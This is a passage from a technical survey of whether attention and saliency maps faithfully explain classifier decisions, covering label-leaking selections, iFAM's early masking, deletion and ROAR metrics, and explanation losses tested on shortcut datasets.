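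*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, which covered a narrow range of models. Transformers have many attention layers and heads, so a single map explains even less of the model's decision. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over layers and heads, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but the average map could not be used to tell success from failure.

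### Selections that give away the label

Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test can be interpreted another way. The recurrent network computes its attention weights from the whole text, so the weights given to the simple network could contain information about the recurrent network's prediction, as well as about which words matter.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. In the paper's extreme example, attention highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the model can then classify very accurately just by checking which end is highlighted, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the reason for the classification.

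To see whether models learn such codes, they added four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every film review. The model could attend only to these tokens and the review's first five words, but the network that set the attention weights took the whole review as input. When the model added up the weighted features, 68% of the attention in positive reviews went to A, and 93% of the attention in negative reviews went to B, C and D. Which of these tokens received the attention therefore revealed the review's label.

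The set-up strongly encourages the model to encode the label in its attention, since the first five words of a review rarely reveal the verdict and the model has no other way to convey it. Bai and colleagues also measured attention on the training reviews. The experiment therefore shows that attention can learn to encode the label, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

They trace the problem to how the model's two halves learn. The half that makes the prediction sees each text only with the selection that the attention layer chose for it, never with a random one. They compare this to judging the health risks of uranium mining from the lifespans of miners, who were stronger than average to begin with. One remedy is to train the predicting half on random selections, freeze it, and then train the attention layer. Another is to weight the training examples by P(y)/P(y|m), where y is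 the label and m the selection, so that an example counts for less if its selection makes the label easy to guess. The table shows how much attention the meaningless tokens received.

| After the attention layer | Reviews | No remedy | Random selections first | Weighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Sum | Negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Trained network | Positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
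| Trained network | Negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

In the third row, weighting the examples raised attention to the meaningless tokens slightly. But these tokens now received almost the same share of attention in positive and negative reviews, so that share no longer indicated the label.

Bai and colleagues found a more telling case with L2X, which selects a fixed number of features. They used it to explain a finished classifier of film reviews by picking ten words from each review, then checked how often the classifier gave the same answer from those words alone. With ordinary L2X, the answers agreed 89.2% of the time. Giving the selector the classifier's answer as well should have helped, but agreement fell to 48.8%, no better than guessing between two answers. The selector had begun to pick words such as "and", apparently as a code for the answer that the model trained alongside it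 had learned to use but the original classifier had not. Training on random selections first raised agreement to 97.1%, and weighting raised it to 94.3%. Neither remedy always works. On images of handwritten digits, training on random selections first reduced agreement from 94.9% to 66.3%, probably because a few random pixels contain too little information about a digit for the model to learn from.

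Hard selection, where the predictor receives only the chosen parts, does not remove this problem. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this point to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which discusses how interpretability methods can learn to encode predictions in their interpretations. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) collects possible examples from earlier work on text. A selector could signal the class through the position or number of the chosen words, or by choosing full stops for one class and commas for the other. In each case, the selector decides the class from the full text, and the predictor only decodes that decision.

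Holvoet blames joint training, since two networks can agree on a code only if they learn together, and measures the effect by bringing in an outsider:

unfaithfulness = accuracy of the selector's own predictor − accuracy of an independent predictor

Both predictors receive the same selected words, but the independent one was trained separately on full texts. If the selector's own predictor gets 90% right and the independent one 60%, the 30-point gap suggests that the selector and its predictor share a private code. The measure can err in both directions. The independent predictor may do badly just because it was not trained on such short fragments. And a selector that has already classified a mixed review as positive can pick out its one word of praise, which any predictor would label positive, so the measure would not detect the problem.

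### Late and early masking

Images raise a further problem even if the selection encodes nothing, because most attention maps weight deep features that already mix information from the whole image. Aniraj and colleagues call this weighting late masking. Early masking instead hides regions of the input before the classifier computes any features from them.

They compared the two on photographs of 200 bird species. The models trained on the original photographs, and the test included the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Some of the models used masks that depend on human-labelled outlines of the birds.

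| Model | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, all layers trained on the birds | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Standard transformer, only the last layer trained | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Outline-based mask, applied late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Outline-based mask, applied early | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| PDiscoFormer (learned mask, applied late) | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| iFAM (learned mask, applied early) | 90.4% | 86.2% |

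A developer who tested only on the original backgrounds would see no sign of a problem in these figures. The standard transformer with all layers trained is the most accurate model on those backgrounds and the least accurate once they change, so it must have learned to use them. With the late mask, the attention map would look ideal because it covers only the bird, yet accuracy on swapped backgrounds is no better than that of a standard transformer without a mask. Applying the same kind of mask early adds 14 points. This is the clearest evidence so far that an attention map can look right while the decision depends on parts of the image the map leaves out.

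### How iFAM hides the background

The early masks in that comparison require outlines, which few datasets have. Aniraj and colleagues' own model, iFAM ("inherently faithful attention maps"), learns its masks from class labels alone. It is the selector and predictor pair introduced earlier, built from two vision transformers.

The selector takes the whole image as input because it needs the context to tell a bird from a branch. It uses PDiscoFormer, an earlier method from the same team, to assign each patch to the background or to one of K parts. Each part has a prototype, a typical list of features shared by all images and classes, so one part may cover heads and another wings. Besides the classification loss, several part-shaping losses encourage the selector to find coherent and distinct parts. The model then merges all the parts into one mask, with sᵤ = 1 for a selected patch and 0 for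 a hidden one.

The predictor is a transformer whose patches exchange information in every layer, so hiding patches once, at the end, would be too late. iFAM therefore adds a number Mᵤᵥ to the raw attention score between patches u and v in every layer, before the softmax:

Mᵤᵥ = −∞ if sᵤ = 0 or sᵥ = 0, and 0 otherwise

Because exp(−∞) is zero, a hidden patch gets a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a patch on a bird's wing has raw scores of 2, 1 and 3 for three patches, the third of which shows water. Without the mask, the attention weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so most of the information the wing patch receives comes from the water. With the mask, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The mask applies in every layer, so information from the water cannot reach the wing patch through another patch either.

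A yes-or-no mask has no useful gradient, so the predictor's errors could not normally be used to train the selector. iFAM computes the prediction with the hard mask but updates the weights as if it had used the selector's soft values, which allows the two networks to train together. The drawback is that the model has to run two networks for each image.

The results on birds carry over to other data, though not equally well. On a test built from nine groups of ImageNet categories, replacing a background typical of the object's category with a random one lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for iFAM and 6.0 for a standard transformer of the same size. Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. On the hardest group of patients, for whom this shortcut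 fails, iFAM reached an AUC of 0.659, which is still poor, and PDiscoFormer reached 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Their overall AUCs were almost the same, 0.921 for iFAM and 0.926 for PDiscoFormer.

### Which components make the difference

Aniraj and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time, starting from a version with four parts.

| Version | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
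|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| No classification loss for the selector | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Predictor frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% |
| No part-shaping losses, one part | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| No second stage | 89.1% | 76.0% |

The second stage matters most. Removing it turns iFAM into a late-masking model, and the resulting 10-point drop is close to the difference between late and early masks in the earlier comparison.

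Using soft masks instead of hard ones lowered accuracy on swapped backgrounds by only 0.4 points. This gives little support to the claim that the background has to disappear completely, although Aniraj and colleagues read it as confirmation. On these bird images, nearly all of the benefit came from masking early. Hard masks are still needed to guarantee that hidden patches have no influence, and that guarantee is useful to users even if accuracy hardly changes.

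They call the part-shaping losses the key advance over earlier selectors because accuracy on swapped backgrounds fell by 6 points when these losses were removed. But the version without them also had one part instead of four. Separating the effects of the two changes would require a version with one part and the shaping losses, which the table of bird results doesn't include.

The same experiments may overstate the benefit of iFAM's second stage on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures. In the training pictures, dogs are mostly outdoors and cats indoors, and all the test pictures are indoors. Accuracy on the harder group was 88.6% for full iFAM and 75.5% without the second stage. However, the paper also reports 75.5% elsewhere for PDiscoFormer with eight parts, and iFAM with eight parts scored only 78.8%. If the table mixes models with different numbers of parts, the second stage may add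 about 3 points on this dataset instead of 13.

### What the selection leaves unexplained

iFAM guarantees that the content of hidden patches cannot reach the predictor. It does not explain why the selector chose the others. The selector is an ordinary deep network that looks at the whole image, including the water behind the bird, and its reasons are as hard to read as those of any other classifier.

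The shape of the mask could also carry information. The predictor receives each patch with its position and influences the selector's choices during training, so the two could in principle learn a code like the one Bai and colleagues found. For example, the selector might include a strip along the bottom of the picture whenever it detects water. The part-shaping losses make this harder because they favour parts that look alike across images, but they don't rule it out.

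Even a selector that accurately shows what the decision rests on can choose the wrong regions. With eight parts on the cat and dog pictures, one part covered pieces of indoor scenery, which are associated with cats in the training data. An advantage of this design is that a user who notices such a part can remove it from every image without retraining. Removing the scenery part raised accuracy on the harder group from 78.8% to 81.7%. On the X-rays, removing the part over the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear, raised the AUC for the hardest group from 0.659 to 0.673 but lowered the overall AUC from 0.921 to 0.906. To know which part to remove, a user has to recognise the bad part or have held-out images on which the shortcut fails.

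As a second correction, which needs no such knowledge, iFAM can drop patches that differ more from their part's prototype than 99% of the training patches did. With eight parts, this raised the overlap between the selected region and the bird on swapped backgrounds from 69% to 72%, and accuracy from 86.2% to 86.9%. Even at 72% overlap, iFAM's predictor regularly receives some background or misses some of the bird.

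Finally, the mask treats all selected patches alike. A user learns that the prediction came from the bird, but not whether it depended on the beak or the wing, and the predictor is an opaque network.

### Replacing the background with noise

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* also applies its mask to the input, but in a softer form. One network looks at the whole image and gives each pixel a mask value M between 0 and 1. The method then mixes the image with random noise that has the same average brightness and contrast:

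masked image = M × image + (1 − M) × noise

A standard classifier, ResNet-18, learns to classify both the original and the masked image. Its training includes noise throughout, so a masked image is not an unusual input. Other losses make the mask sparse and smooth and keep the classifier's features for the two images similar. Without the sparsity loss, the masks became almost uniformly white, because the classification loss does not encourage masking.

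On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 69.8% for the new model on full images and 68.0% on masked ones. Masking lowered accuracy by anywhere from less than a point on lung scans to 8 points on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs. With the ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the ordinary model scored 57.2%, while the new one scored 57.3% on full images and 60.0% on masked ones. Learning with masks therefore did not make the classifier itself less dependent on backgrounds, and the new model did better only when the mask hid them. On a set of photographs of objects in misleading surroundings, all versions were right about 2% of the time.

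The gain of about 3 points is much smaller than iFAM's on the birds, but the datasets and networks differ too much for a fair comparison. One likely reason for a difference is that the noise masks let some of the original signal through, while iFAM removes hidden patches entirely. A pixel with a mask value of 0.3 keeps 30% of its signal, and the average mask value in a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures was about 0.5.

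The method's central claim is that its masks show sufficient evidence for a prediction, since the classifier can make that prediction from the masked image alone. Apart from the reservation about leaks, this is true of the masked prediction, and the paper states clearly that the mask does not fully explain the decision. The paper says less about the prediction from the full image, which is more accurate. It suggests comparing the two predictions and treating a disagreement as a sign that something outside the mask played a part. But the predictions can agree even when they are based on different evidence. For example, a classifier could recognise a gull by its wings in the masked image and by the beach in the full one.

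The mask also comes from a network that sees the whole image and is trained together with the classifier. The design does not prevent the two networks from encoding the label in the mask, and the published experiments do not test whether this happens.

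## How can the reliability of an explanation be measured?

The true reasons for a deep classifier's prediction are unknown, so researchers cannot check an attention map or a saliency map against them directly. Instead, they test for properties that a reliable map should have. Randomisation tests, for example, check whether a map depends on the model's weights at all. Stricter tests compare the map with regions that people marked, remove parts of the input and record how the prediction changes, or use networks in which some regions cannot affect the score.

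### Overlap with marked regions

Three common scores measure how well a map agrees with a marked region, such as the outline of a dog:

- The pointing game checks whether the hottest point of the map lies inside the region. The score is the share of images for which it does.
- Relevance mass is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside the region.
- Intersection over union, the measure of overlap in the CAMAL experiments, is the shared area divided by the total area, counting only the part of the map above a threshold.

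The four-cell map in the CAMAL example has heat values of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the dog is in the first two cells. The hottest cell is on the dog, so the map counts as a hit in the pointing game. Its relevance mass is 1.1/1.6, or 0.69. A threshold of 0.3 leaves the first and third cells, which gives an intersection over union of 1/3.

All three scores measure plausibility. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A faithful map would mark the road, which would lower its score.

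Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, constructed an extreme case using a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which the exact contribution of each pixel is its weight times its value. These contributions scored 100% in the pointing game. Wang and Wang then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it raised the scores of all ten digits equally. Accuracy stayed at 79.5%, but the corner now had the largest contribution in every image, and the pointing game score fell to 0%. Arguably, an explanation of the choice between digits should leave the corner out, since it does not affect that choice. The pointing game cannot settle this, because it only compares the map with the marked box, without using the model.

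Coarse maps also have an advantage in the pointing game. A widely used program counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value lies in the region, and hundreds of pixels tie in an attention map of 14 by 14 cells. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, which removed most of the lead that LIME and KernelSHAP gained from their large superpixels.

### Deletion, insertion and their counterparts for text

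Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility, and later studies applied them to CAMAL, INTR and IA-ViT. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are removed or added. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion.

For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

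DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined similar measures for text, which IvRA later turned into training losses:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the rationale)
sufficiency = p(x) − p(rationale only)

In the film-review example for IvRA, removing the top words lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 60%, so comprehensiveness is 0.30 (higher is better). If the model is still 85% confident when given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). When an explanation scores every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

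The seven datasets also contain human rationales, so they can be used to test whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful. Attention agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on five datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven.

### Comparing two different models

Deletion scores work best for ranking several maps of the same model. Between models, they also reflect differences that have nothing to do with the explanations. Suppose that two classifiers explain the same image, and a program deletes regions in three equal steps:

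| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Area | Area ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The area is the average height of the curve. For model A, the average heights over the three steps are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.15, so the area is 0.40. Model B has a smaller area, which makes its explanation look more faithful, but the area is smaller mainly because B was less confident to begin with. Relative to its starting value, A's confidence falls faster, which reverses the order. Built-in designs often change a model's confidence, as bounded logit attention did on the bird photographs, so this problem affects many comparisons with standard classifiers.

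*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses two linear models to show that dividing by the starting confidence isn't enough to make deletion scores comparable between models. Each model has four inputs and a score of 1. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. If we remove the inputs from largest to smallest, the score falls by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. Both explanations are exact, but the second looks more faithful because its model relies on fewer inputs. By the same logic, an auxiliary loss that makes a classifier depend on fewer regions can improve its deletion score without making its explanation more accurate.

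Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the best and worst possible scores for each model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits come from removing the inputs in the least damaging order and in the most damaging order. With these limits, both linear models score 1. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so a search program approximates the limits, which takes about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

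On the same short business reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of methods within a model. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores between models. The comparisons of IvRA and IA-ViT with post-hoc explanations of ordinary models have the same weakness.

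### Deleted inputs are unfamiliar inputs

Even after normalising, an ordinary classifier's confidence may fall because the holes in a photograph disrupt its prediction rather than because evidence is missing. This problem is the reason for the validity condition.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, compared with 76.7% of intact ones. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs classified 63.5% of the damaged ones correctly. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on damaged ones.

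The choice of replacement can also determine which explanation method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models, where the score is a constant plus the sum of wᵢxᵢ over all pixels. Setting pixel i to zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the score, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give the best deletion order. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so the plain gradient gives the best order. For a ResNet-50, the ranking of more than 15 methods under deletion changed with the replacement. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any in the training data. None of the standard replacements tested both removed the evidence and kept the images natural.

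A random map can score better than Grad-CAM on a deletion test, which measures how quickly a classifier's accuracy falls as pixels are deleted in the order an explanation ranks them. Wang and Wang found that deleting pixels at random lowered the accuracy of VGG-16, an image classifier, faster than deleting them in Grad-CAM's order. Random deletion scatters small holes across the image, which probably disturbs the network more than removing connected areas, as Grad-CAM's order does.

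### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar, altered images. They compute a map of pixel importance for every training and test image and replace the highest-rated pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the more useful information the removed pixels contained. By this measure, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, did much better.

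ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs by testing a new network instead of the one that the maps explain. If a bird's beak and wing both identify its species, but the original network used only the beak, a faithful map will mark the beak. Once the beak is removed, the new network can learn to use the wing, so its accuracy will hardly fall and the faithful map will score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant evidence, and suggest removing several different amounts of the image to detect the redundancy. The shape of a hole can also reveal the label, since a heron-shaped hole still suggests a heron.

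Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR favours blurry maps. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71.0% after they removed half of the pixels at random and 28.2% after they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, although neither removal used any information about the model. Blurring the maps of existing methods, which cannot add such information either, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Scattered holes do more damage than connected ones when the network is not retrained, and retraining reverses this. With or without retraining, part of the score depends on the shape of the map, and a coarse attention map would benefit under ROAR.

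These tests remain standard in medical work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends insertion, deletion and ROAR, among other checks.

### Training the classifier for the test

Developers can satisfy the validity condition without the second network by training the classifier itself on inputs with missing parts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) with RoBERTa, a language model that they adapted to 16 classification datasets. They left half of the texts in each training batch intact and hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others.

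Training with hidden tokens did not lower average accuracy on intact texts, although it was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. To check that the models could handle hidden tokens, the team first hid every token in the text. A sensible model should then be as accurate as always guessing the most common class. Models trained with hidden tokens roughly matched that accuracy, while ordinary models fell below it. In a statistical test of the models' internal features, partly hidden texts consistently resembled familiar inputs only in models trained with hidden tokens.

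The team then measured faithfulness by hiding the highest-rated 10% of tokens, recomputing the explanation, hiding the next 10%, and so on. For a set of film-review sentences, the table shows how much lower accuracy was than when random tokens were hidden, averaged over all steps. The second column is for versions that distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, and the third is for versions that ignore the sign.

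| Method | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | – |
| Hiding one token at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

For the two best methods that had both signed and unsigned versions, whether the scores kept their sign mattered more than which of the two methods was used. None of the explanations tested was an attention map, but attention weights are never negative, so attention maps would probably have the same disadvantage as unsigned scores. The top two methods also work by hiding tokens, as the test does, which gives them an advantage over the gradient methods.

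Madsen and colleagues argue that their training makes explanations more faithful as well as easier to test. They could not show directly that faithfulness improved, because the test is not valid for a model without the training. The results also cover only the newly trained models, so they are not evidence that explanations of a classifier already in use are faithful.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) apply the same idea to images. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training the classifier with one random patch covered in half of the images. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position cannot reveal the label. They then cover each patch in turn, record how far the class score falls, and calculate the rank correlation between these falls and the patches' attributions. A correlation of 1 means that the attributions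 rank the patches in the same order as the falls. Only the order within each image counts, so lower confidence does not improve a model's result, and the test can compare different models, including those with built-in explanations.

The extra training barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images (76.1% before and 76.9% after). It raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch of each image was covered, so part of the original drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with covered images. The ranking of explanation methods was nearly the same with plain, random and blurred replacements. The test's main weakness is that it covers only one patch at a time, so evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the image counts as unimportant.

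### Networks with impossible attributions

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, test explanations without replacing pixels. They join four photographs in a two-by-two grid. In an earlier test of this kind, the Grid Pointing Game, a standard network classifies the whole grid, and the map for each class should lie on the photograph of that class. But if two of the photographs show similar dogs, the network may use both to recognise one breed. A faithful map would then mark both, and the test would wrongly penalise it.

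In the DiFull scheme, the network processes each of the four photographs in a grid separately, with a separate final layer for each. The score for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution outside it must be wrong. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

Gradient methods passed DiFull almost perfectly, because the gradient is exactly zero for disconnected pixels. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages the gradients over the whole grid and so cannot distinguish which of the two produced the score. But DiFull can only prove a map wrong, not show whether the attributions inside the correct photograph are right. The gradient methods that passed it did poorly in the Grid Pointing Game, where their pixel maps spread almost evenly over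 the four photographs.

Rao and colleagues also found that comparisons are unfair if the methods explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last grid of features, while integrated gradients explains the whole network, starting from the pixels. When they applied integrated gradients to the last grid too, it located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. A last-layer attention map has the same advantage over pixel maps.

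### A case study with breast MRI

Choices like these affected the results of *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a medical study by Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026). They trained a transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 of the 1,022 scans for testing. They explained its predictions with seven kinds of saliency map and deleted the patches of each scan in steps of 5%.

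They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with extreme black, extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, gave the patch a weight of zero inside the transformer, as iFAM does. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for some of the maps. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention from all layers and weights it by the gradient of the class score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

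| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order, probably because the patches were so unnatural that the classifier failed regardless of which parts of the image they covered. With attention masking, all three maps in the table clearly beat a random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks, but by differences well within the margin of error.

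They also point out that some maps explain a particular class, while an attention map is the same for every class. With attention masking, the last layer's attention had a deletion area of 0.407, clearly worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose to 0.475, worse than attention's. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from its information about the class. However, averaging may also damage the maps in other ways, and they do not claim that averaging is the best way to remove this information.

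Poolpol and colleagues recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific maps separately from other maps, and testing maps numerically before doctors interpret them. Most of the class-specific maps marked the lesion in malignant scans, but their deletion scores differed considerably, so a doctor could not have identified the more faithful ones by eye. The study covers a single transformer, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so its ranking of methods may not hold for better classifiers. Training with hidden patches would prepare a classifier for incomplete scans, but attention masking alone does not.

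### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The simplest fair way to compare built-in and post-hoc explanations is to use both on the same classifier. Grad-CAM or occlusion can also be applied to a classifier with a built-in attention map. Both resulting maps then describe the same predictions, so differences between classifiers in confidence or in the number of regions they rely on cannot bias the comparison.

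A single classifier cannot show whether developers should build attention into a model in the first place. That requires comparing the built-in maps of one model with the post-hoc maps of another, and several things then need to be the same:

- Training: both models should learn from the same data and practise on the same kinds of masked input. Otherwise, a model that met masked images in training will react less to deletion than a standard one.
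- The question: both maps should explain the score of the same class, and both should either show evidence against it or leave it out.
- Depth and detail: both maps should start from the same layer, or at least have the same resolution.
- Removal: the program should remove equal areas and replace them in the same way. A random order that removes regions of similar shape shows how much of the score comes from shape alone.
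- Scale: the scores should depend only on rankings within each image, or on each model's own best and worst possible results.
- Independence from training: neither model should have trained on the test itself. As *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rise sharply while a classifier's performance on its task stays the same.

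## Does an explanation loss change what the model relies on?

An explanation loss can make the explanation map highlight the marked evidence without changing what the classifier relies on. To check for a change, researchers can train classifiers on images with a known shortcut and then test them on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A classifier that relied on the shortcut loses accuracy.

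### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose. They pasted small pictures of clothing, in ten categories, at random places on photographs, and the classifier had to name the garment. Each version of the dataset contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. It matched as often as in training in one set of test images, and 10% of the time in another, which is chance level for ten categories.

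The team trained a ResNet18 from random weights and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The rationale was the outline of the garment, which four losses used in different ways. These losses come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for networks that answer questions about pictures.

| Loss | What the network receives | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The garment alone on a plain background | Naming the garment correctly |
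| Uncertainty | The image with the garment covered | Giving all ten categories equal probability |
| Invariance | The full image | Less heat outside the outline |
| Alignment | The full image | A map that matches the outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty train the network on altered images and don't need a map. Invariance and Alignment compute a gradient map at each training step. For the four-cell map in the CAMAL example, the Invariance loss is 0.31, the share of heat outside the object. The Alignment loss is 0.23, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the outline.

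### What happened to accuracy

The ordinary networks learned the shortcuts. As the shortcut matched the garment more often, ResNet18's accuracy rose on test images with the same shortcut and fell on those with random shortcuts, most steeply for patches and tints.

The Sufficiency loss helped most, raising accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The gains were clearest for patches and for backgrounds that nearly always matched the garment. The Invariance and Alignment losses raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and the Uncertainty loss rarely helped. The benefits did not add up when all four losses were combined, but the loss weights came from the separate experiments and were not tuned together. When the training data contained no shortcut, none of the losses made a noteworthy difference.

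Accuracy often fell on images with the original shortcut, as one would expect when a network stops using a cue that still predicts the label in those images.

All these gains are somewhat optimistic because, for each setting, Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the loss weight that gave the highest accuracy on the images with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose the weight this way because they don't have such images.

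The losses on the map may also have been too weak. The Invariance loss usually ranged from about the size of the classification loss down to a hundredth of it, and its weight never exceeded 1. Ross and colleagues recommended making the explanation and classification losses about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues found that small weights already shifted the maps and that larger ones added little. Their finding makes weak losses a less likely explanation, but it is about the maps rather than the model's decisions.

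The team also tested reliance directly by showing the networks only the garment or only the shortcut:

preference for the garment = accuracy on garments alone − accuracy on shortcuts alone

A network that names 60% of the garments correctly from the garment alone and 90% from the patch alone has a preference of −30 points. The ordinary ResNet18 was more accurate from the patch alone than from the garment alone at all three strengths. Sufficiency shifted the preference towards the garment most reliably, again for patches and strongly matched backgrounds. Part of this shift comes from practice, since Sufficiency trains the network on garments alone, which make up half of the test. The accuracy gains on complete images do not have this problem.

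### Why colour shortcuts resist correction

Sufficiency works by removing the shortcut from some of the training images. When the program cuts out the garment, the corner patch and the background disappear, so the network has to learn the garment's shape. But a tint also covers the garment, so a cut-out shirt is still as blue as it was in the original image, and the network can still use the colour.

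Losses on the map have a similar problem, because they reward heat inside the outline, and a network that relies on the tint of the shirt's pixels already has its heat there. Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency for tints than for the other shortcuts, but mainly because Sufficiency did worse. Their own gains were still small and inconsistent.

The overall contrast of one hospital's X-rays poses the same problem for a radiologist's outline of the lungs. It also affects any method that only chooses regions, including a built-in attention map and iFAM's early masks.

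### What happened to the maps

Invariance and Alignment improved the maps much more than the decisions, raising the share of heat on the garment by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency, which had changed the networks' behaviour most, had a smaller effect on the maps.

The improvement also depended on how the team computed the map. Training used the plain gradient, and maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also rely on gradients, improved in much the same way. Maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP showed smaller and less consistent improvements. If the networks had begun relying on the garment, one would expect methods that hide parts of the image to show it too.

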